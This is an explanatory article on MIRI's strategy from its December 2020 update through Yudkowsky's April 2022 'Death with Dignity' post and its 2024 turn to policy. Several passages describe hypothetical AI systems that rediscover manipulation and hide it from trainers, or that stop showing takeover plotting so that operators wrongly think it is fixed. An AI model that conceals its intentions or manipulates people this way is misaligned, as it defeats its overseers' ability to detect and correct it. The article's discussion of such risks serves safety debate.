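# MIRI's strategy from its December 2020 update to "Death with Dignity" (April 2022)

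## The failed research programme and the cancelled move, 2020–2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. In December 2020 it said that the research programme it had cared about most since 2017 had largely failed. It spent 2021 looking for another plan and nearly moved its office out of the San Francisco Bay Area, but decided that its future was too unsettled to justify the move. In April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he treated human survival as unlikely and asked how people should work on the problem given that. Readers still disagree about what the post meant for MIRI and whether its pessimism was right.

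Yudkowsky started MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim, nearly the opposite of its later one, was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence brings greater morality. MIRI (2024) dates the change to about 2003, after Yudkowsky looked into the theory and decided it was completely wrong. In 2020 and 2021 Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director, Malo Bourgon was its chief operating officer and Rob Bensinger handled its communications.

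Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

### The 2017 research directions

Before 2017 MIRI was known mainly for "agent foundations", mathematical work on what an agent is and how it should reason, most of which it published. Unlike a chess program, which stands outside its board and knows all the rules, an AGI would be part of the world it reasons about, much smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself. Standard theory handles such agents badly. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

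Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the goal of MIRI's research "deconfusion", by which he meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Nobody at MIRI expected to build an AGI out of logical induction. Soares gave the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. He thought people were still similarly confused when they used words like "optimization" and "aiming" about AI.

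In its fundraising post, MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new directions grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein, and they targeted gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI. In gradient descent, a developer starts with a very large set of numbers, measures how badly the resulting program does on some examples, nudges every number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The final program often works very well, but no one has designed its inner workings. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream and use birth control. An AI trained to be good at one goal might likewise end up pursuing another.

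MIRI therefore sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but that people could understand and aim from the start. It also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. They did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience, and Soares conceded that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He was still confident, writing, "None of us expect this research to die soon." MIRI was hiring because the work could use good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare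 kind of mathematician.

The public never saw the technical content, because in 2018 MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stayed inside unless someone decided to release them. Soares worried that some insights about alignment could help others build dangerous systems sooner, and he did not think anyone could tell in advance which ones. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower bound through every calculation and makes computing more trustworthy without making it faster. MIRI should spread those widely. Others might be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would not be shared outside. He acknowledged substantial drawbacks: MIRI would get less outside feedback, hiring would be harder, and donors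 could not tell whether the work deserved support. Another drawback became obvious two years later, when the programme failed and no one outside MIRI could examine why.

### The update of 21 December 2020

A year before the announcement, MIRI was still reporting "steady progress", with some disappointment about concrete results. Its yearly update, written by Bourgon and published on 21 December (MIRI 2020), was much blunter, mostly because it included a statement from Soares. He wrote that the project to find new foundations had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

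The programme's two most senior backers had stopped believing in it enough to lead it, but Soares did not report a proof that the approach was impossible or an experiment that had refuted it. He said he could not tell whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, the difficulty of the field, or flaws in the underlying theory. The uncertainty matters because each diagnosis calls for a different response. A team that has executed a good idea badly should try again, while a team with a bad theory should stop. If the field is simply that hard, the next plan will probably run into the same difficulty.

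Time was the deciding factor. Soares argued that alignment researchers work under a deadline, since someone will eventually build the first AGI on whatever foundations exist by then. In his view, even sound research is worth little if it needs longer than the time remaining, and its researchers do better to switch to something with a real chance of succeeding before AGI is built. He gave no date for the deadline. In 2018 he had described "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines" among his colleagues, and the update does not say how far they had since converged.

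The argument also assumes that a faster plan exists or that somebody can find one. MIRI did not claim to have one, and Soares described the organisation as regrouping and "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". Bourgon wrote that the research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals in the field, that losing faith in MIRI's own programme had not made the alternatives look any better, and that its next directions would probably not resemble the popular ones. He did not explain in the update how MIRI had reached this view of other proposals or its lower estimate of its own work.

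MIRI did not shut the programme down entirely. Many people there, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue it by finding the mistakes in their approach. Some of the programme's staff stayed to try this, others turned to different experiments, and others left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Bourgon sketched three possible futures for MIRI, which could overlap. It might become a home for several alignment approaches that borrowed from one another, commit to one entirely new approach after a period of exploration, or carry the insights of the 2017 work into later plans in another form. MIRI's newsletter said it was "scaling back" the work, a gentler phrase than Soares had used.

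MIRI's public mathematical research continued. Bourgon named two pieces from 2020 as the most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be wrong. Bourgon warned that the published work was not representative of MIRI's research as a whole.

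### Money

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, compared with a forecast of $6.8 million. Most of the extra money went to relocating staff and pandemic precautions. Bourgon guessed that MIRI would spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, a wide range because, he said, the strategy might shift. He counted 2020 income of $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) had already reported $340,000 of the fund's money, along with an anonymous gift of about $275,000 in euros.

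Much larger sums arrived the following spring, when cryptocurrency prices were high. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts on 13 May. An anonymous investor had given tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, on condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million of the money in each year from 2021 to 2024 and keep the remaining $5.6 million or so for 2025. Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, had given ether worth $4,378,159 the day before. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) called these its two largest individual donations ever. (The May announcement also puts Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant at about $7.7 million, well above the figure in Bourgon's update. The likeliest explanation is that the grant covered more than one year and Bourgon counted only the part for 2020.)

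MIRI did not change course for lack of money. When it announced that the 2017 programme had failed, it described its funding situation as good, and it held no fundraiser that winter. It received nearly $20 million in new gifts five months later, but did not make the programme central to its work again.

### How outsiders read the update

Some readers concluded that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied in the online discussion that work on that older agenda continued, and that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017. One of these readers then explained that they had used "agent foundations" to mean any research into the basic nature of agency, and in that sense the claim was roughly right.

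The confusion was understandable, because in 2018 Soares himself had presented the new work as taking new approaches to the same sort of problem, and had warned that anyone unimpressed by logical induction would probably dislike the new work too. Later events support the correction, at least in the narrow sense. MIRI later reported that its agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though it did not try to expand the team.

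Donors could not see the research that had failed. An outside reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors each year wrote in December 2020 that MIRI had good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong, but declined to recommend funding so large an organisation after years without tangible evidence. The reviewer wrote this before the update, then added a note about the news on Christmas Day and left readers to evaluate it. A year later the same reviewer told donors that most of the engineers had left, but that this hardly changed the assessment, because the secret programme had never earned much credit. Secrecy had therefore lost MIRI support while the programme ran, but it also made the failure less damaging. By the end of 2021 MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly five years of spending, and was again not running a fundraiser.

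### The search for a new home

The plan to leave Berkeley grew out of the pandemic. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups. They liked this more than they had expected, and MIRI reported "surprisingly large benefits", including shorter feedback cycles and more willingness to change direction. It named the shift away from the 2017 programme as the biggest such change.

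This is weak evidence for the benefits of living in the country, because it comes from the participants themselves after less than a year in which nearly everything else about their work had also changed. Bourgon partly acknowledged this, noting that short research retreats get much of their energy from being new and ending soon, and that he only suspected a more lasting cause. But MIRI staff had already been considering leaving the Bay Area for several years, partly because of its housing crisis and local culture, and moving was now easier than usual because so many people had already been displaced.

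In May 2021, Bensinger (2021) announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that "MIRI is moving (with high probability)!" He asked the public for advice and expected a decision within about six weeks. MIRI wanted a campus, or land to build one on, of at least 20 acres and ideally more than 50. The site had to be quiet and close to nature, yet within driving distance of restaurants and ride-hailing. The top priority was a good place to think, which Bensinger tied directly to the December update. Researchers should be able to go for long walks and talk, and the local mood should not make them feel that trying to save the world is silly. The surrounding town also had to be somewhere staff and their partners would want to live, with affordable housing, a relaxed and LGBTQ-friendly culture, stable taxes and little prospect of political violence.

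Few places passed. After hundreds of hours of searching, the team had narrowed the United States to 30 promising areas and found suitable campuses in two of them:

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 90,000 | about 24,000 |
| Nearest big city | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car | New York, 65–75 minutes by train |
| Attractions | forest trails, a lively town, closer to Bay Area contacts | wooded hills, New York City, less construction needed |
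| Main worries | cloud and rain, especially in winter | Lyme disease from ticks, higher state taxes |

Bensinger gave about a 50% chance that MIRI would move to one of these areas or somewhere similar, and the other 50% to it abandoning the campus idea and taking ordinary offices in a pleasant city such as Reno, Nevada. Both outcomes involved leaving, so he gave no weight to staying beyond any doubt implied by "with high probability".

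The most serious objection in the comments was about recruitment. One commenter, who stressed that they were not speaking for Open Philanthropy, felt "pretty bad" about both favourites because they were so far from major cities. Hiring good people was arguably the most important thing MIRI had to be able to do, and candidates with working partners would be the most likely to refuse, since couples can find two jobs far more easily in a large metropolitan area. Another commenter replied that people could live in New York and take the train to Peekskill against the rush-hour flow, but this helps only one of the two sites, and only people willing to make a long commute. Others warned about Bellingham's short, dark winter days.

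On 28 June Bensinger added an announcement to the top of the post from Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member who had been leading the search. Borgeson wrote that MIRI had decided against leaving the Bay Area unless a new reason arose. The two sites had come to look worse. Bellingham seemed too isolated, and its low winter light now worried the team more. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, a risk MIRI was still investigating when it stopped looking. But the main reason Borgeson gave was that MIRI had become less sure of its strategy since the December update. It did not want to pay "a big up-front move cost" based on a guess about what that strategy would be in two or five years.

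The reasoning is sound, because a campus is worth its price only if the organisation still needs one some years later, and by mid-2021 MIRI could not say how many researchers it would employ or what they would be doing. Oddly, the strategic upheaval that led MIRI to stay in June had been a reason to move in December, when it wanted a better place to think because it needed new ideas. Borgeson added that over the next year or so MIRI would put less emphasis on working from Berkeley and expected some staff to live elsewhere, which kept part of the benefit of moving at much less expense.

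### What MIRI did in 2021 and 2022

Bourgon later listed what MIRI had done in these two years, beginning with the search for more promising plans that Soares had described in December 2020. MIRI also kept supporting agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, tried some other research ideas, and helped set up a co-working space for other groups, including Redwood Research. MIRI often directed engineers who did not fit its own narrow needs to Redwood, an AI safety organisation. It also offered prizes for a training dataset under the name Visible Thoughts.

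MIRI's search did not produce a new technical programme to commit to, and its next clear change of strategy came in 2023, when it turned to policy and public communication. After several years of keeping most of its research private, MIRI began to argue publicly with other people who worked on AI risk and to write down its background views at length. It did this in a series of dialogues in late 2021 and in a November discussion where Yudkowsky explained how bleak he thought the situation had become.

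## Yudkowsky's argument in "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky was talking about dying with dignity well before he used the phrase in a title. In early September 2021 he opened an online chat room to invited participants, most of whom asked their questions anonymously. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November. One participant asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could dictate it. He answered "I don't know", called the position "incredibly grim" and added that he saw no way out of it through hard work alone.

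His one piece of general advice was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that shows his model of the world to be wrong in a way that makes survival easier. Since nobody knew what the surprise would be, preparing for it probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the most likely course of events under his model. People who are handling a losing position well are better able to use a piece of luck.

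### Why he thought the position was lost

Yudkowsky blamed technical difficulty more than politics. If Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built an AGI first and handled it cautiously, somebody else would still build one between three months and two years later, then a third group would, and eventually one of them would turn the system up to a lethal level. To prevent this, the first group would need its AI to do something powerful enough to stop all the others, such as designing microscopic machines, Yudkowsky's usual example. Humans could not tell by inspecting such a design whether it was safe, so they would have to know that the AI was trustworthy before they used its output. He didn't think anyone could get that far in two years. One participant objected that this was really humanity's failure to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a world with a "collective telepathic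 hivemind", and that at any plausible level of cooperation the problem was technical.

He also explained why he expected ordinary training to fail. If a young AI were taught that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then made far more capable without further lessons, it would probably work out that the answer is 4, because its general grasp of arithmetic runs deeper than the exception. Yudkowsky expected the same if developers trained an AI not to manipulate people. They can train against manipulation only in simple settings where they can detect it, and in harder settings the AI would rediscover manipulation as a useful means and conceal it. By then they could not correct the mistake, because the AI would have killed them. A participant replied that designers would notice such faults early, and that an AI able to solve hard problems would already need something deeper than a surface patch.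 Neither persuaded the other, and much of the later post's pessimism depends on Yudkowsky being right about this.

He had a low opinion of other people's work and thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems in favour of projects that were sure to yield a paper. He was less critical of two researchers. He thought Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the few people looking for foundational ideas, though he considered those ideas "all wrong". He expected Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of trained neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late".

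Yudkowsky himself wanted a sizeable machine learning project that published nothing and employed only people he could trust. He thought anyone who got a miracle would need such a team to take advantage of it, but he did not know how to set one up. In a preface, he relayed the researcher Andrew Critch's reminder that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it.

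Yudkowsky kept using the phrase in dialogues that MIRI published over the next few months, and the document *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects these passages. In a dialogue with Soares and the investor Jaan Tallinn, he imagined an AI that openly plots to take over because it has not yet realised that it should hide this. Its operators find an excuse to continue, and when the plotting disappears they congratulate themselves on having fixed it. He then ranked several failures by dignity. A careful team trains its AI on easy cases and holds back harder ones as a test. Training on the test cases too is less dignified, carrying on after the AI fails the test is less dignified still, and never having thought of a test is the least dignified. This was still a loose ranking of how competently people fail, and Yudkowsky did not give dignity a unit until April.

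### The post of 1 April 2022

Yudkowsky admitted near the start of the post that MIRI had not solved alignment, and then described how he expected things to go. In his scenario, Olah's line of research makes enough progress that somebody at DeepMind can warn that a newly trained system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do. Nobody knows, because detecting a dangerous intention doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without one. The managers decide to continue because the warning might be mistaken, rival companies are close behind, and stopping won't save anybody if the pessimists are right. The warning sign disappears soon afterward.

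A sensible person could give any of the managers' reasons, and nobody in this story has to be wicked. The story assumes that there is no known remedy and that competitors would refuse to wait, and Yudkowsky thought both would be true. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff) both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

He still thought it was better to have the warning than not, because without Olah, people would be much less likely even to try to read the system's intentions. He defended MIRI's record in a similar way, arguing that nobody could be sure a serious attempt at alignment would fail until someone had made one.

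Someone who wants humanity to survive but thinks its chances are close to zero has trouble caring about a project that doubles those chances, because the change is only "from 0% to 0%". Some people in that position give up, and others talk themselves into better odds than the evidence supports. Yudkowsky suggested that they instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would, which they can achieve.

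### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so an action earns dignity by the amount it raises them. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and doubling the odds adds one bit.

| Survival before | Odds | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
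|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | about 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | about 67% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 95% | 4.7 |

Probability plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky put humanity in the "basement" of the curve, where even very good work produces almost no visible change in probability. His "0%" must be rounded, since doubling a chance of exactly zero would not raise it. The bits still add up, so ten of them would take humanity from 0.1% to slightly better than even. He agreed that enough dignity would in principle mean not dying at all, but told readers not to set their hearts on it. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits while further bad news made the situation look worse.

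One commenter, who rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims, still gave a good reason for counting in bits. Suppose alignment succeeds if research quality passes some unknown threshold. If the possible quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fat tails, then the log odds of success are (average quality − threshold) / spread. Raising the average by a fixed amount adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on how much a project helps while disagreeing on how much more humanity needs. The commenter imagined a breakthrough that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% by an optimist's estimate and from 99% to 98% by Yudkowsky's. The optimist's improvement is ten times larger in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in bits, at about 1.2 and 1.0.

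When the starting probability of survival is known, bits and probability rank actions the same way, because each rises whenever the other does. The rankings can differ when the starting probability is uncertain. Suppose, in an example that is not Yudkowsky's, that the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, depending on some undiscovered fact about AI. Project A adds two bits, but only if the true figure is 0.1%. Project B adds one bit, but only if the true figure is 50%. On average, A adds 1 bit and B adds half a bit, so someone maximizing dignity will choose A. But A only raises 0.1% to about 0.4%, an average gain of 0.15 percentage points over the two cases. B raises 50% to about 67%, an average gain of about 8.3 points, which is more than fifty times as large.

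Another commenter raised a version of this problem under the post. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance, but its average log odds are lower. A person who maximised average log odds might even avoid learning how bad things were, because at low probabilities, splitting one estimate into a better and a worse one lowers the average log odds.

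Yudkowsky conceded the main point in his reply. He wrote that the long-term goal is to maximize the absolute probability of survival, and that dignity is a short-term goal, at least until humanity's odds are no longer so low. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of his money on each bet because he expects to make many more. By his own account, then, B is the right choice, and dignity is a motivational aid that usually favors the same actions as maximizing the chance of survival. It is least reliable for people who are unsure whether the situation is nearly hopeless or the odds are roughly even, which must include many of his readers.

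### Acting on a convenient assumption

Yudkowsky spent much of the post on people who have a clever scheme that almost certainly won't work. They may argue that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they should act as though it can. This is sometimes good reasoning. A bridge player who can make the contract only if a particular opponent holds the king should play as if that opponent has it. But the player can go through all the possible deals and see that there is no other hope, which people working on AI cannot do.

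Yudkowsky's main objection to staking everything on one particular piece of luck was that surviving worlds don't look like that. He thought that in most surviving worlds, people kept an accurate view of a terrible situation until something went unexpectedly right, and then had the resources and clear heads to use it. Anyone who has staked everything on one piece of luck will probably be in no position to use a different one.

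He added that people rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it's false as well. If five independent assumptions each have a 30% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.24%, so the person is almost certainly planning for a world that isn't the real one. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were an argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count. He also expected their schemes to do active harm, because someone who answers every criticism of their scheme with "otherwise we're all doomed" has stopped listening to criticism.

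These arguments hold up well even for a reader who thinks the odds are much better. Yudkowsky also made a shakier claim, that if a plan in a complicated and untested field looks 40% likely to work, it has a 0% chance in real life. Even a plan that looked certain to him might have only about a 50% chance. He argued that alignment is like rocketry and computer security, but worse. The target is small, forces that the designer did not foresee break things, and nobody can fully test the system before it matters.

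A plan could be that much worse than it looks if the planner overestimates how reliable each part is. If ten parts must all work and the planner thinks each is 91% reliable, the plan seems to have about a 40% chance of success. If each is really 60% reliable, the chance is 0.6%. This shows only that such a drop is possible, and Yudkowsky gave no record of how plans that experts rated at 40% had fared. Rocketry is also less discouraging than he implied. The first Saturn V flew successfully in 1967, after engineers had spent years testing its engines and stages on the ground. He could fairly reply that nobody can safely test a dangerously capable AI beforehand. That is a good reason to lower the estimate of a plan's chances, but not to lower it to zero.

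An automatic discount from 40% to nothing leaves the person with the plan no way to answer. Yudkowsky argued better in the September discussion, where he raised an objection that could help the two sides make progress. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had proposed that computers should run only AI software that comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys safety limits. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. Someone might prove a bound on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, he argued, but that has nothing to do with whether the AI is trying to kill people. Omohundro replied that engineers could formally describe physical limits, such as a rule that a robot butler must not leave the premises, but admitted that he was still unsure how to constrain an AI's use of language.

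### Lying and breaking rules

Yudkowsky imagined a reader asking whether it would be better to lie about the odds, to keep people calm and raise more money. In response, he again appealed to the need to be ready for a miracle. If hope appeared, he argued, people would suddenly need to work together on whatever it required. Those who had heard only comforting lies would not share the liar's understanding of the situation, and would have no reason to believe the liar's new story.

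Yudkowsky took the same view of breaking other ethical rules. He allowed that there might be an argument worth having if the violation would really save the world. But he thought no such option existed in real life, so the person would do something terrible and everyone would die anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He also knew that desperate people talk themselves into things, and that a film audience would immediately recognise a character arguing for one necessary crime as the villain. He recommended thinking in terms of dignity partly because it gives the right answer without a long calculation that a desperate person could get wrong.

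A commenter objected that people should adopt a rule-breaking strategy if it offered even one extra chance in 100,000. Yudkowsky replied that people who assume they must gain something by abandoning their ethics only harm the surviving worlds. He was more positive about desperate measures that do no damage when they fail.

The argument works best for a pessimist. Someone who thinks a dishonest plan has a 40% chance of saving the world doesn't believe they would be giving up their ethics only to fail anyway. Yudkowsky would say the true chance is zero, but he supported that claim least. His points about trust and self-deception are a stronger defence, because they still apply when the odds are good.

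Yudkowsky thought speaking plainly carried risks. Some people might believe him about the danger, reject his advice on how to behave, and do something unhelpful. In September he had been wary of public fear for a related reason. He said a campaign to frighten people might gain a few months or years, but might also make it impossible to run the project that could take advantage of a miracle, or persuade governments that they had to build AGI first. In April he wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He still opposed running through the streets wailing, which would make belief in the danger look like a failure of self-control. But he thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked about the problem.

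### Working less hard, and the April Fool's question

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting death quietly, which he called ridiculous because it would do nothing for the odds. He did say he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard. He had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree, which he did not regret. The table above shows why the timing made sense. One bit added nearly 17 percentage points to the chance of survival at 50%, but adds only a tenth of a point at 0.1%. His slowing down is another sign that he ultimately cared about probability, since someone who valued only bits would have had no reason to do so.

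In the last exchange, an imaginary reader points out the date and asks whether the post is just an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get that desperate. The reader asks how to decide whether to live in the world where the post is a joke or the one where it is serious. Yudkowsky says to work out what is true and consider nothing else. When the reader would rather have somebody else decide, he replies that plenty of very serious people will say AGI is thirty years away, and tells the reader to go have fun.

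He had just said that he wanted to give people who might panic an easy line of retreat, and the joke gives them one. But it fits poorly with his case for plain speech, because he offers a comforting falsehood after writing several thousand words against such falsehoods. Some readers who didn't want a retreat couldn't tell whether he meant the rest of the post until Bensinger explained that only the title and this last answer were jokes.

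## What the post meant for MIRI as an organisation

Yudkowsky's title announced a new strategy for MIRI, and readers wanted to know whether there was one. Bensinger answered in the comments with a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. He said the title was a joke partly because "death with dignity" isn't a strategy. It combines a belief that humanity will probably die with a way to stay motivated, which is to count dignity. He added that Yudkowsky sincerely held the belief, had found counting dignity useful, and was recommending it to anyone who shared his pessimism.

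Bensinger then went through five possible readings of the post and accepted one. He agreed that the largest share of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence, thought humanity's chances were very low and would keep making decisions accordingly. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, he said, and would become more optimistic if the situation improved. It would not require researchers to think in terms of dignity, and not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below about 5%.

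He also argued that pessimism among MIRI's leaders was not new. In 2014, before Soares became executive director, the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where he was impressed by how cooperative and well informed some important people seemed. It fell again when the political situation got worse and when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reported that Soares stopped saving for retirement about ten years ago and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

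MIRI's leaders were gloomy long before April 2022, but Bensinger's guess about why Yudkowsky wrote the post suggests that their strategy was changing, even if they had not adopted a new one. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had become gloomier still and were less sure which actions would help. They had also come to put more hope in candid discussion and clear thinking across the wider community.

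### What five survey answers can show

Bensinger's evidence that MIRI's researchers disagreed came from a survey he had run the year before. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

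Five answers are enough to refute a claim about everyone. Three of these people gave at least a 30% chance that misaligned AI would not ruin the future, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of success below 5%.

Five answers are not enough to establish what MIRI researchers typically thought. Seventeen of the people Bensinger wrote to worked at MIRI, so most of them either did not reply or did not name their employer, and he warned that the five might be much more pessimistic or optimistic than their colleagues. The answers are also not estimates of the chance of extinction, because the question counts a future in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had as a bad outcome, and excludes a disaster caused by an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted. Small differences in interpretation also changed the answers. One respondent who answered 96% added that the figure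 might be 85% if the question left out cases where the people deploying the AI didn't care what it did.

Across all organisations, the median answer to the second question was 30%, less than half of the lowest answer from MIRI. MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, but all those who replied were pessimistic by the standards of the field. Bensinger had overestimated how widely others shared his worry. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim much like his first question, but in the survey only 11 of 19 did.

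### Readers who saw no direction

The reader who had prompted Bensinger's explanation thanked him, but wasn't surprised that a post that joked about which of its parts were jokes had confused people. This reader recalled Yudkowsky saying, in the dialogues of the previous months, that MIRI's recent work would fail, that nearly everyone else's would too, and that MIRI did not know where to go next. A significant minority of readers had found it plausible that MIRI temporarily had no coherent strategy.

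Bensinger replied that a high p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, isn't evidence of incoherence. He also objected to holding pessimistic estimates to a higher standard than optimistic ones. The reader answered that their complaint was instead that Yudkowsky seemed to have become more pessimistic without explaining what had changed his mind. Bensinger thought the long published chat logs were meant to explain that, but he agreed that MIRI was "overdue for a MIRI strategy post" and hoped to publish one soon. MIRI published its next strategy update 21 months later.

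The reader's last question was the hardest. If Yudkowsky thought that almost every approach would fail, but was not telling other researchers to quit or to join MIRI, what did he want them to do? Some of them felt they had been "hung out to dry". Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's "I don't know" from the September 2021 discussion and then gave his own recommendations:

- Think more clearly, and help machine learning researchers and other scientists to understand the situation.
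- Work out why people disagree so much about AI risk, and try to settle the disagreements.
- Try to solve alignment, especially by new approaches. Better ways of understanding trained models, or alternative methods that produce more understandable ones, seemed the most important.
- List the plausible miracles, and decide in advance what evidence would show that one was happening.
- Build teams that could use a miracle, for instance by helping Redwood Research become world-class at machine learning experiments.

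This is reasonable advice for a field with no leading approach, and someone who had given up would not recommend it. But it covers most of what a person could do about AI risk, and it left open which of these things MIRI would do.

Later in 2022, Bensinger wrote more bluntly that Yudkowsky and Soares still knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on or to make MIRI's main focus. He said they were writing up their views partly because they had fewer good uses for their time. Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches so that the field could move to whichever worked best.

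The critics were therefore largely right about MIRI, though the post was poor evidence for their view. MIRI still had goals and several research projects, but no central plan. The reader who had called MIRI incoherent reached a similar view, concluding instead that its next strategy was "still in flux".

### The turn to policy

The plan came in 2023. When MIRI announced in October that Bourgon would replace Soares as chief executive, a commenter was already welcoming its greater attention to public communication. Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024, writing that MIRI was making policy and communications its top focus "after several years of reorienting and exploring different options".

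MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless hands. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI would continue its alignment research, but at a lower priority.

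Bourgon wrote that, until recently, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international halt, despite the lack of progress on one, because a halt had looked so difficult. That changed because MIRI lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the staff more than they had anticipated. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. Soares had given no date in 2020 when he said that the 2017 programme was too slow, so the poll is the best available indication of how much time MIRI thought it had.

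Bourgon called policy efforts, the focus of the new plan, "very unlikely to save us", and considered every other plan he knew of even less likely to. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same attitude in April 2022, when he told people to improve bad odds without pretending that they were good. Bensinger was right that this attitude isn't a strategy, but MIRI chose its next strategy in that spirit.

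Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but argued that research was what MIRI did best and that it should hire more people for experimental work. She wanted the research to support regulators, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

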